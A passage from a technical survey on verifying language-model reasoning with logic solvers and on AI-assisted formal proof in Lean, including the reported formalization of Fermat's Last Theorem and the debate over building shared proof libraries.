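| Premise 4 | A monitor with a resolution of 1080p has no type-C port | ∀x (A1080p(x) → ¬TypeC(x)) |
| Premise 5 | LG34 is in the lab | LabMonitor(lg-34) |
| Step 1, from premises 5 and 2 | LG34 is cheaper than its original price | Discounted(lg-34) |
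| Step 2, from step 1 and premise 3 | LG34 has a resolution of 1080p | A1080p(lg-34) |

For step 1, the solver receives premises 5 and 2 and the negated conclusion, ¬Discounted(lg-34). Substituting lg-34 for x in premise 2 gives LabMonitor(lg-34) → Discounted(lg-34). With premise 5, this implies Discounted(lg-34), which contradicts the negated conclusion. The three formulas can't all be true, so step 1 follows from premises 5 and 2.

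For step 2, the solver receives Discounted(lg-34), premise 3 and ¬A1080p(lg-34). Premise 3 gives Discounted(lg-34) → A1080p(lg-34), so the three inputs again contradict each other. The question was whether LG34 lacks a resolution of 1080p, and the derivation shows that the answer is no.

If step 1 had cited only premise 2, it would have failed, because premise 2 and ¬Discounted(lg-34) are both true if LG34 is a full-price monitor somewhere else.

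### Premises that the model supplies

Most arguments leave some premises unstated, so a solver that used only the stated ones would reject a lot of good reasoning. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to propose the missing premises.

In VeriCoT's main example, a document contains the rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. Charlie, born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob. A model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies. The claim about his age doesn't follow from his birth year without a premise connecting the two, so VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. As a formula, this is ∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)). For Charlie in 2023, the limit is 2023 − 2005 = 18, so the solver accepts the step.

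VeriCoT sorts failed steps into three groups. A step is a contradiction if its negation follows from what the system has already established, ungrounded if the model can't find premises that make the step follow, and untranslatable if the model can't express it as a formula. These labels are easy to get wrong. Feng and colleagues say that "Charlie is at most 15" would be inconsistent with the premise about ages, but the step is ungrounded by their own definitions, because that premise only caps his age at 18 and he could be 15 or younger.

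The label also depends on which premises the model extracts. In a puzzle about animals, the reasoning included the claim that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. The puzzle contradicts this by stating that the rabbit eats the dog, but the model hadn't extracted that sentence as a premise, so VeriCoT labeled the claim ungrounded.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (computer-generated puzzles), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (tax law), using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

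| Dataset | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when the reasoning passed | Correct answers overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Two rival methods passed far less of the reasoning, at most 14.8% on ProofWriter and under 7% on the other two datasets. On ProofWriter, passing is a good sign that the answer is right, but on BioASQ it is a very weak one. These figures are based on final answers, so they don't show how many of the accepted steps were valid.

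When Feng and colleagues stopped the model from supplying premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. So nearly every pass relied on premises the model had taken from the source text or from common sense. This is risky because the right extra premise can make any step valid. For example, the argument "some ducks are birds and no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals" is invalid. If the model adds "all ducks are birds", the argument passes, and nobody would object to the premise. Whether the model has filled a harmless gap or hidden a mistake depends on what the writer had in mind.

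VeriCoT can use another language model to judge the added premises. On the tax cases, the judge rated 77.0% of the common-sense premises necessary and 83.9% acceptable, so about one in six was unacceptable.

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin) also lets a model add "common knowledge" premises, but with some mechanical safeguards. The program stops if the added premises include the conclusion, but this check catches only an exact copy. It would miss an added premise of the form "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion".

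The program also checks that the premises can all be true together, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Suppose they include both "the mouse is green" and "the mouse is not green". The list is then unsatisfiable whatever negated conclusion the program adds, so without the check, the solver would accept even "the mouse is made of glass". Contradictions came up on ProofWriter, whose puzzles often contain rules that clash with common knowledge.

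The results depended heavily on the kind of question. With GPT-4o as the translator, FoVer judged 74.2% of model-written answers correctly on MuSiQue, which asks for specific facts, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4o alone. On StrategyQA, FoVer did worse than GPT-4o alone, scoring 59.2% against 79.2%. More than a quarter of FoVer's StrategyQA translations didn't run, which Pei and colleagues attribute to the vaguer wording of those questions. One question contained the phrase "longer than every number discovered in Pi", which is hard to turn into a formula.

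### Ten models and 10,830 answers

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, gave 1,083 problems to ten models and checked all 10,830 answers with a system called MATP. In MATP, GPT-4o translates the premises, reasoning steps and conclusion together into formal logic, which makes it more likely to use the same symbol for the same idea throughout. Vampire, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to prove or refute each step from the premises. If it can do neither, MATP marks the step as unknown.

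MATP also collects the steps it could prove and tests whether they entail the conclusion. This catches reasoning that is correct at every step but proves the wrong thing. For example, in a puzzle about whether Fiona is not big, GPT-3.5 showed that Anne is big but still gave the right answer about Fiona.

To measure accuracy, the researchers labeled the steps in 600 answers by hand. They scored each method by macro F1, which gives equal weight to the "true", "false" and "unknown" verdicts and runs from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge the same steps directly.

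| Problems | MATP | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProntoQA-OOD (invented categories) | 94.3 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| ProofWriter | 91.2 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| FOLIO (written by people) | 84.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 |

The baselines are old models, and the 600 answers included only those whose translations ran, so the comparison makes MATP look better than it is. The system failed to analyze about 1% of the answers on the two artificial datasets but 31.9% on FOLIO, mostly because of bad translations.

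MATP also uses known answers to decide when to retry a translation, which a checker of new arguments couldn't do. If Vampire's result for the conclusion differs from the known answer, GPT-4o translates the whole problem again, up to a limit of three attempts. Even with these retries, the result matched the known answer for only 70.9% of the FOLIO translations that ran.

### How translations go wrong

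On FOLIO, 88.3% of MATP's translated premises were logically equivalent to the reference formulas. If a problem has five premises and errors are independent, the chance that all five translations are right is 54%.

Ansari and Liza describe a small error. The dataset translates the premise that Wildfeed "exists as an unannounced program" as ∃x (Wildfeed(x) ∧ Unannounced(x) ∧ Program(x)), which means that something is a Wildfeed, is unannounced and is a program. The next step in the derivation is that Wildfeed is a program, which OpenAI's o3-mini translated as Program(Wildfeed).

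The step looks obviously correct, but the solver rejects it. In the premise, "Wildfeed" is a predicate, like "cat", while in the translated step it is the name of a particular thing, and nothing connects the two. Suppose one object is a Wildfeed, unannounced and a program, and another is named Wildfeed but isn't a program. Then the premise is true and the translated conclusion is false. A faithful translation of the step is ∃x (Wildfeed(x) ∧ Program(x)), which follows from the premise by dropping "unannounced".

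That mistake caused a false rejection, which a person can find by looking at the rejected step. A bad translation can also cause a false acceptance, which leaves the reader no rejected step to check. In a ProntoQA puzzle, GPT-4o translated "or" as "and" in the premise that Alex was a gorpus, a sterpus or a numpus. The solver would then accept "Alex is a sterpus", although the puzzle's premises neither prove nor disprove it.

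Some sentences have no good translation into first-order logic, which has no symbols for "might" or "probably". In a tax case, VeriCoT couldn't translate the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications". When VeriCoT reported this, the model deleted the remark as unnecessary, and the reasoning passed. MATP removes sentences with words such as "possible" or "not necessarily" before translating. A doubt that could matter to the conclusion would disappear in the same way.

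Feedback of this kind makes reasoning easier to translate, but not necessarily better. After Claude revised its failed reasoning on ProofWriter, the share that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, pass rates rose by 8 to 10 points and accuracy by about one point.

Comparisons are awkward to translate too. A translator can write "Airbus made more revenue than Boeing" as MoreRevenue(airbus, boeing), but the solver treats MoreRevenue as an arbitrary relation. It can't derive that Boeing made less unless someone supplies a premise relating "more" to "less".

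### Accepting fewer steps

In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) avoid many translation errors by translating less of each sentence into logic. Their system, VANESSA, uses hand-written grammatical patterns to split sentences at words such as "and", "or" and "if". It doesn't break down the remaining pieces, such as "Alex plays football", any further. In its strict mode, two pieces match only if they are identical, while in a looser mode it uses a language model to check whether one piece implies another.

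Sadeddine and Suchanek hand-labeled 5,194 steps from 1,409 chains of reasoning. The table covers the 606 steps that Llama 3 wrote for FOLIO problems, about 406 of them valid. The counts are approximate and were calculated from the reported precision (the share of accepted steps that are valid) and recall (the share of valid steps accepted). LINC is an earlier system that combines a language model's translations with a theorem prover.

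| Checker | Valid steps accepted (of 406) | Invalid steps accepted (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VANESSA, strict mode | 106 | 3 |
| LINC | 223 | 33 |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 | 260 | 61 |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 and an ordinary solver | 280 | 126 |
| Llama 3 alone | 361 | 127 |

On FOLIO reasoning from three models, strict mode rarely accepted an invalid step, but it left most of the valid ones for someone else to check. Its precision was between 0.94 and 0.97, and its recall was between 0.16 and 0.26. It did much worse on EntailmentBank, where steps often rephrase earlier sentences: it accepted only 4% of the valid steps, and about a quarter of the steps it accepted were invalid.

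The looser mode goes wrong when the language model uses facts from outside the argument. In one example, the premises were "all professional tennis players are athletes" and "Djokovic is an athlete", and the conclusion was "Djokovic is a professional tennis player". VANESSA accepted the argument because the model had classified the second premise as implying the conclusion, probably because the conclusion is true.

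The difference between the third and fourth rows comes from VANESSA's rules of inference. An ordinary solver accepts "if all pigs can fly, then the Earth revolves around the Sun", because an "if" statement in classical logic is true whenever its second part is. VANESSA's rules require the proof of an "if" statement to use its first part. Similar rules stop it from deriving arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction. These restrictions make VANESSA miss some arguments that are valid in classical logic, but it also accepts about half as many invalid steps.

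### An audit of derivations that people wrote

Researchers often grade a model's reasoning against derivations written by people. In October 2026, Ansari and Liza reported how well those derivations performed on the same kind of check.

P-FOLIO has 871 problems with a human derivation. Ansari and Liza kept 386 for their audit. They excluded problems without a definite true-or-false answer and problems whose formulas were unreadable, needed their brackets repaired or didn't entail the dataset's own answer. Of the 763 problems with readable formulas and a definite answer, 354 had formulas that didn't entail that answer. The audit therefore covers the problems with the most usable formulas.

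o3-mini translated the steps, with instructions not to correct anything that looked wrong, and Z3 tested each one against the premises and earlier steps that its author had cited. If a step failed, Z3 tested it again using all the premises of the problem. The researchers then examined the steps that still failed.

| Result | Steps (of 1,514) |
| --- | --- |
| No usable translation | 143 |
| Stopped before reaching the solver, usually because a cited step was missing | 66 |
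| Followed from what the author cited | 1,075 |
| Followed only from the full set of premises | 191 |
| Human reasoning error | 21 |
| Translation error | 11 |
| Error in the dataset's formulas | 7 |

Only 202 of the 386 derivations (52.3%) passed completely. Another 173 contained at least one step that failed the procedure, and the remaining 11 didn't reach the required conclusion.

Most of the 230 steps that the solver rejected had incomplete citations. In one, the author concluded that some German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The author cited the premise listing Heinrich Schmidt's memberships but not the one identifying him as a German politician. The omission is a defect in the derivation, though a reader could fix it in seconds.

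The 21 human errors were 9% of the rejections. One problem included the premise that the song "As It Was" was not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The problem's author concluded that it was neither. But the premise means only that at least one of the two is false, so the song could still be from the 12th century.

The dataset's own formulas caused seven failures. In one, the formula for a premise calling Bob a businessman was BusinessPerson(bob), which also covers businesswomen, so the solver couldn't confirm that Bob was a businessman.

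Ansari and Liza also checked a random sample of 50 steps that had passed. They judged 46 of the translations (92%) to be faithful, with a plausible range of 81% to 97%. Three others were stronger than the original sentence. If the premises are translated correctly, this alone can't make an invalid step pass, because premises that imply the stronger claim also imply the weaker one. The last translation treated a predicate as a name, which might have hidden an error.

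So the solver's rejections were mostly poor evidence that a person had reasoned badly, even though the solver worked correctly. Someone who graded a language model against these derivations could easily blame the model for a defect in the derivations.

### Checking each step before the next

The other systems check reasoning after the model has finished it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it, so that the model doesn't build on a bad one.

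The model has to write each step in a fixed format that lists the premises it uses, any background assumptions, and the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step and judges whether its assumptions are acceptable, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. The system combines these results into a score. If the score is too low, the model gets a report of what went wrong and tries again from that point. After two failed attempts, the system accepts the best-scoring version, so a finished answer can still contain steps that failed.

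Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of problems, with and without the checks. GPT-4o-mini improved the most of the commercial models. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, and the share of problems with a correct answer and no failed steps rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. GPT-5-nano's accuracy rose by only two points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hardly changed. On tax law, Gemini did worse with the checks, and the share of its steps that failed rose from 55.0% to 68.4%.

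The gains in verified steps are hard to interpret because the same kind of check both guides the model and measures the result. A model could improve its score by writing sentences that are easy for GPT-4o-mini to translate. The gains in accuracy don't have this problem, but most are small.

### Training models to write checkable steps

Developers can also train the model to write in a form that is easier to check. If the model names a rule at every step, as Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to do, a checker can compare the formulas directly instead of searching for a proof. The checker can then catch wrongly named rules, which Ansari and Liza's procedure does not check for, but it can also reject a valid step because the rule is misnamed. Even when a formal summary has no errors, the prose beside it can differ in meaning, so someone who relies on the prose still has to compare the two.

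Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT to choose training examples for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training on reasoning that had passed the check gave 51.1% accuracy on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3% for randomly chosen reasoning. On BioASQ the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%. They then trained the model to prefer reasoning that passed the check to reasoning that failed it. The model's pass rate rose by about four percentage points on each dataset, but its accuracy changed by less than one point.

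Hu and colleagues trained three small models to catch their own errors without a solver. They used about 6,000 examples from LogicTrack, many of which contained a bad step, a marker meaning "go back", and a corrected step. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 68.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49.6% to 63.1% for Mistral 7B.

But the steps themselves didn't become easier to verify. Averaged over the eight sets of problems, the share of steps that failed the check rose from 41.5% to 43.2% for Llama and from 37.9% to 46.3% for Mistral. Keeping the solver in the loop, without this training, cut Llama's share to 18.6%.

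## Checking a proof down to axioms and inference rules

An SMT solver can confirm that a step follows from certain formulas, but it doesn't check whether those formulas are correct. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, relies on far fewer assumptions. People or models write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and the software checks every inference back to a few axioms. If a proof relies on an earlier theorem, that theorem needs a checked proof too. Leonardo de Moura developed Lean at Microsoft in 2013. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

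### Statements as types and proofs as terms

In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as "number" or "text". A function that counts the letters in a text has the type text → number, so the compiler rejects code that applies it to a number.

Lean uses the same machinery for logic. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "for every x, P(x)" is a function that turns any x into a proof of P(x). Lean can therefore check a proof by checking that the term has the right type. Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967, already used this idea, according to *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026).

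In Lean, the argument about Fae the cat takes five lines:

```
theorem fae_is_carnivore (Animal : Type) (Cat Carnivore : Animal → Prop)
    (fae : Animal) (h1 : ∀ x, Cat x → Carnivore x) (h2 : Cat fae) :
    Carnivore fae := by
  apply h1
  exact h2
```

| Line | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Names the theorem and introduces a type of animals and two predicates. Prop is the type of all statements, so Cat turns an animal into a statement, such as "Fae is a cat" |
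| 2 | Introduces Fae and the two premises. h1 stands for a proof that every cat is a carnivore, and h2 for a proof that Fae is a cat |
| 3 | States the conclusion. The word "by" means that instructions for building the proof follow |
| 4 | Matches the goal, Carnivore fae, with the conclusion of h1. This works if x is fae, and it leaves a new goal, Cat fae |
| 5 | Offers h2 as the proof of Cat fae. No goals remain |

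The instructions in lines 4 and 5, called tactics, build the term h1 fae h2. This term is the proof, and Lean passes it to the kernel. The kernel checks that h1 takes an animal and that fae is one, so h1 fae has the type Cat fae → Carnivore fae. This means h1 fae is a function that takes a proof of Cat fae. The kernel then checks that h2 is such a proof, so the whole term has the type Carnivore fae, as the theorem requires. The first check is universal instantiation and the second is modus ponens, the same rules as in the original derivation.

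If someone swapped the second premise and the conclusion, h2 would have the type Carnivore fae. The kernel would reject the term because h1 fae needs a proof of Cat fae.

The kernel checks only the term that a tactic produces, so a complicated or even faulty tactic doesn't make the result unreliable. At worst, the tactic fails to produce a term or produces one that the kernel rejects. The same is true of a language model that writes the proof. People do have to trust the kernel, but they can test it against others. Lean's developers list several independent kernels written in different programming languages, because a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that running either one alone would miss.

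The proof about Fae uses no axioms, only the kernel's rules for functions. Most mathematics in Lean also uses one or more of three standard axioms. The first, propext, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound lets an author treat related objects as equal, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. Classical.choice supplies an element of any type that has one, and together with the other two it implies that every statement is either true or false. A command lists the axioms behind any theorem. If the author has left a gap in the proof using the placeholder "sorry", the list includes an extra axiom.

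### Why formal proof seemed impractical

Until recently, most mathematicians had good reason not to use proof assistants. A formal proof was many times longer than the original, took experts years to write, and needed formal versions of everything the original cited, most of which didn't exist. Checking down to the axioms was therefore out of reach for nearly all mathematics. Even people doing this work agreed that it was hard. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) called such work "a large labor-intensive undertaking" while *Flyspeck*, a project to formalize Hales's proof of the conjecture, was under way.

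The usual measure of the extra length is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. De Bruijn put it at something like 10 or 20 for Automath and observed that it didn't grow in the later parts of a book. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk compressed both files before measuring them, so that long names and blank spaces would hardly count. He got factors of 3.7, 3.1 and 4.1 for three texts.

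Most published values are rougher. For Gödel's incompleteness theorems, *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) compares 30 pages of 35 lines, or 1,050 lines, with 12,400 lines of code, a factor of about 12. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives factors of about 13, 21 and 25 for three sets of results, and attributes them to the many intermediate arguments missing from the original proofs. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a factor just below 1. Its background theory was already in the library, and automation handled many of the steps. The paper describes a factor of 4 as more typical and 10 as not unusual.

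So the factor depends on how much the original author left out and how much the library already contains. The writing was slow, which makes a factor of 10 hard to tolerate. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) gives the time as half a week per page, for 80 pages.

### The Kepler conjecture and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with large computer calculations. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. The full proof was published nearly eight years after submission, although the referees had not fully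 certified it.

Hales had announced Flyspeck in 2003, out of frustration with the delay. The collaboration finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. The proof it checked has 300 pages of text, so each page took about three and a half weeks of work, seven times the 2012 figure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the project also verified three computer programs. One of them had to establish nearly a thousand inequalities, which took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The main part of the proof takes about five hours to check.

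Most of the checking used HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has a few hundred lines of code, ten inference rules and three axioms. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors. But Hales had rewritten the proof to make it easier to formalize, so they don't claim to have verified the original. The theorem is as certain as any in mathematics, but the original text that the referees struggled with may still contain mistakes.

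Peter Scholze started the Liquid Tensor Experiment because he had "some small lingering doubts" about his proof of a theorem on liquid vector spaces, which belong to a new approach to analysis that he was developing with Dustin Clausen. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) reports that he asked the Lean community to check it in December 2020, and that a team led by Johan Commelin finished in July 2022. The proof needed only minor corrections.

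Lean's developers say that the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But checking this single theorem took 19 months and the work of well over a dozen people, with a lot of input from Scholze.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize a modern proof, but he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

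Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude formalized a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Dozens of agents running an internal research model worked in parallel. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent picked a statement from the graph, proved it, and made it available to the others. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early.

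Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a formal proof with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. The proof runs to about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate, and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean code and no mathematics.

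In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that he compiled the code and ran an independent comparison of the final statement and proof on a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. It checked out, though compiling took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. According to Asher's *Formalize everything, now!* (2026), the build takes about five and a half hours on 96 cores with over 150 GB of memory, and the separate check takes another 15 hours on one core with up to 300 GB. These requirements are far beyond a laptop, but an ordinary cloud provider can rent out a suitable machine for a day.

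Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and he says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the formalization. It is much more useful for testing the old argument against formal proof, because the theorem draws on thousands of pages of difficult literature.

### Formal proofs are still long

The claim about length has held up, and some of the new code is longer than anything people would have written.

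Several projects that formalized textbooks or papers give page counts. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30,000 Claude agents formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) covers a standard topology textbook. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the formalization of 20 research papers on optimization. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the mathematician Scott Armstrong describes formalizing a long paper he wrote with Vlad Vicol.

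| Source text | Pages | Lines of formal code | Lines per page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of the Kepler conjecture (written by people) | 300 | 500,000 | 1,700 |
| Combinatorics textbook | 500 | 130,000 | 260 |
| Topology textbook | 241 | 85,472 | 350 |
| 20 optimization papers | 411 | 110,910 | 270 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's paper | 145 | 270,000 | 1,900 |

If a printed page has 40 lines, these figures correspond to de Bruijn factors between about 6 and 47. The factors aren't strictly comparable, since some projects had to prove background results that others found in a library. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case, with about 100,000 lines of Lean for each of the 129 pages in Wiles's 1995 paper, but most of the code proves results that the paper only cites. Even if the cited results filled 5,000 pages, the factor would be 65.

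The factor is larger in some subjects. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow suspects that it is very large for proofs in complexity theory. A reader replied that it was around 1,000 for three basic results about Turing machines because the bookkeeping is painful.

Wiedijk suggested that people would start using proof assistants for serious work once the factor dropped below some threshold. Instead, models took over the writing, and the factor stopped mattering much to the people involved. Long proofs still take more computing time, and their code is hard to read or reuse.

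### Who does the work, and what it costs

Formalizing Armstrong's 145-page paper took about 36 hours. He and his collaborators also formalized two well-known sets of results about the equations of fluid flow, in roughly 48 hours each. In April 2026, he did not expect to be formalizing his own articles by the end of the year.

The procedure is now simple enough to teach. The model reads the paper, writes its statements in Lean with "sorry" in place of each proof, and then replaces each "sorry" with a proof. When Lean rejects an attempt, it returns the error message and the remaining goals, and the model tries again. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides prompts for any paper under 150 pages that depends on nothing outside Mathlib.

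In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) says more than a dozen mathematicians in his field have now verified papers this way. He says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but estimates that ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that a model had formalized his results correctly. He also uses Lean while a paper is in progress. A long paper on differential equations might have five or six largely separate parts, and verifying one lets him take more risks with the next.

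Someone outside a field can also check its proofs this way, up to a point. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, the computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel (2026) describes choosing a recent paper on financial mathematics, a subject he calls himself "quite clueless" about. Over three weeks, using a consumer subscription and mostly just encouraging Claude to keep going, he got more than 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.

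These are reports from people who succeeded, many of whom chose papers that suited the method. Bai and colleagues' experiment is more systematic, though it covers only one area of mathematics. All 20 of their projects compiled with no placeholders left, but reviewers found that 21 of the 494 statements didn't match the papers.

Gloeckle and colleagues' agents formalized a textbook in one week with about $100,000 of computing, or around $200 per page and $300 per target theorem or definition. For comparison, at $100,000 a year, half a week of an expert's time costs nearly $1,000. About half of the tokens the agents read went to runs cut short by technical problems. The researchers think fixing problems like these could reduce the cost by a factor of 3 to 10 without better models.

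Other projects look far cheaper. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) reports spending about $100 on subscriptions to produce 130,000 lines. If that work covered even half of the 241-page textbook, it cost less than a dollar per page. But a subscription price may be well below the cost of the computing, so the two figures measure different things. Bai and colleagues report tokens instead of dollars, and their totals work out to about 5.4 million per page, not counting a final stage that shortened the proofs.

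Anthropic didn't give the cost of the Fermat project in its announcement, but it reported that the agents produced about six billion tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues paid about $25 per million output tokens, and output tokens made up only 14% of their bill. At the same rates and proportions, formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost about $1.1 million, or $36 per theorem. This is a guess, since nobody outside Anthropic could buy the model. The cost would be in the same range as Buzzard's grant, for a project that went much further and took 11 days.

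### The missing libraries

The old argument was also right that formal proofs depend on libraries, and progress on libraries is less complete. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines, written by more than 700 people. It covers most undergraduate mathematics but only parts of what researchers use.

Asher gives an example of how much longer a formal proof can get when the library lacks the mathematics it needs. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The argument is short, but it uses class field theory, a deep part of number theory that the Mathlib library didn't contain. A formal version that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while one that proved everything took 1.2 million.

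Models can now write the missing background, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem, so a gap in the library no longer makes a formal proof impossible, but it does make one more expensive. Bai and colleagues first had a model formalize part of a textbook, then used the result for all 20 papers. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that formalizing 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks would supply the definitions and tools needed to state the vast majority of modern research theorems. At $100,000 each, this would cost $100 million to $1 billion, or $10 million to about $330 million with the savings they expect.

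### Whether to formalize everything quickly

Jared Duker Lichtman has called for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project to translate all known mathematics into formal code. He estimates that this would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, 4,000 times the size of Mathlib. Asher supports the plan because every group formalizes its own prerequisites, in incompatible forms. With a single public library, mathematicians would need to formalize each prerequisite only once.

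Seven leading members of the Lean community replied in October 2026 with *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They like the goal but worry about rushing toward it. They mainly argue that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. When the theorem was never in doubt, certifying its correctness adds almost nothing, so the benefit has to come from what mathematicians can do with the code afterward. They expect the Fermat code to have little ongoing value for this reason. Anthropic itself says that Mathlib wouldn't accept the code in its current form.

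Their best evidence is a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions. A company called Math, Inc. used AI to finish the formalization before the original team could. The team tried to clean up the company's code, found it wasn't worth the effort, and discarded it. They then wrote the proof properly, still with a lot of help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues say that a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than none. They worry that a failed crash program would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make a second attempt hard to fund. Their claim seems too strong for any single piece of code, since the sphere-packing team could discard theirs. It is more plausible for a library, because bad definitions get harder to replace as more theorems depend on them. Gloeckle and colleagues saw this on a small scale when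 their agents defined the same object three times. One definition had 8,000 lines of code depending on it, so the agents kept it and proved it equivalent to a shared version.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Asher also says that the Fermat code would be difficult to build on, and Avigad and colleagues think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner, according to Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*. They disagree mainly about how much human review a shared library needs before others rely on it. Alonso reports that the seven want public review of every addition, no duplicated definitions, and a nonprofit platform that mathematicians control. Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of Mathlib, emphasizes the human role even more. In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding*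 (2026), he argues that understanding is precisely what formalization produces.

Their objection has less force when the question is whether a language model's new argument is right. Avigad and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but say there is little doubt that the result is correct, because a Lean proof came with it. The same goes for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026, which Lean has also checked. Code that nobody reuses can still settle whether a theorem is true. But if everyone writes such code instead of building the shared library, the next short argument may again need 1.2 million lines rather than 33,000.

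## What a computer-checked proof leaves for people to judge

If Lean accepts a proof, people can rely on the theorem without reading the proof, as long as it's the theorem they had in mind and Lean hasn't accepted the proof in error. On November 12, 2026, Kevin Buzzard published four questions on his blog, Xena, for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a result, particularly when the code is AI-generated. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Buzzard noted that for many of the papers OpenAI released in October, nobody had yet answered all four.

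### Statements that miss their target

The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement, and it has no information about what the author meant to state. Buzzard gives this example:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean compiles a definition stating that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. To correct it, both a and b must be required to be positive. Requiring only c to be positive would still allow 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

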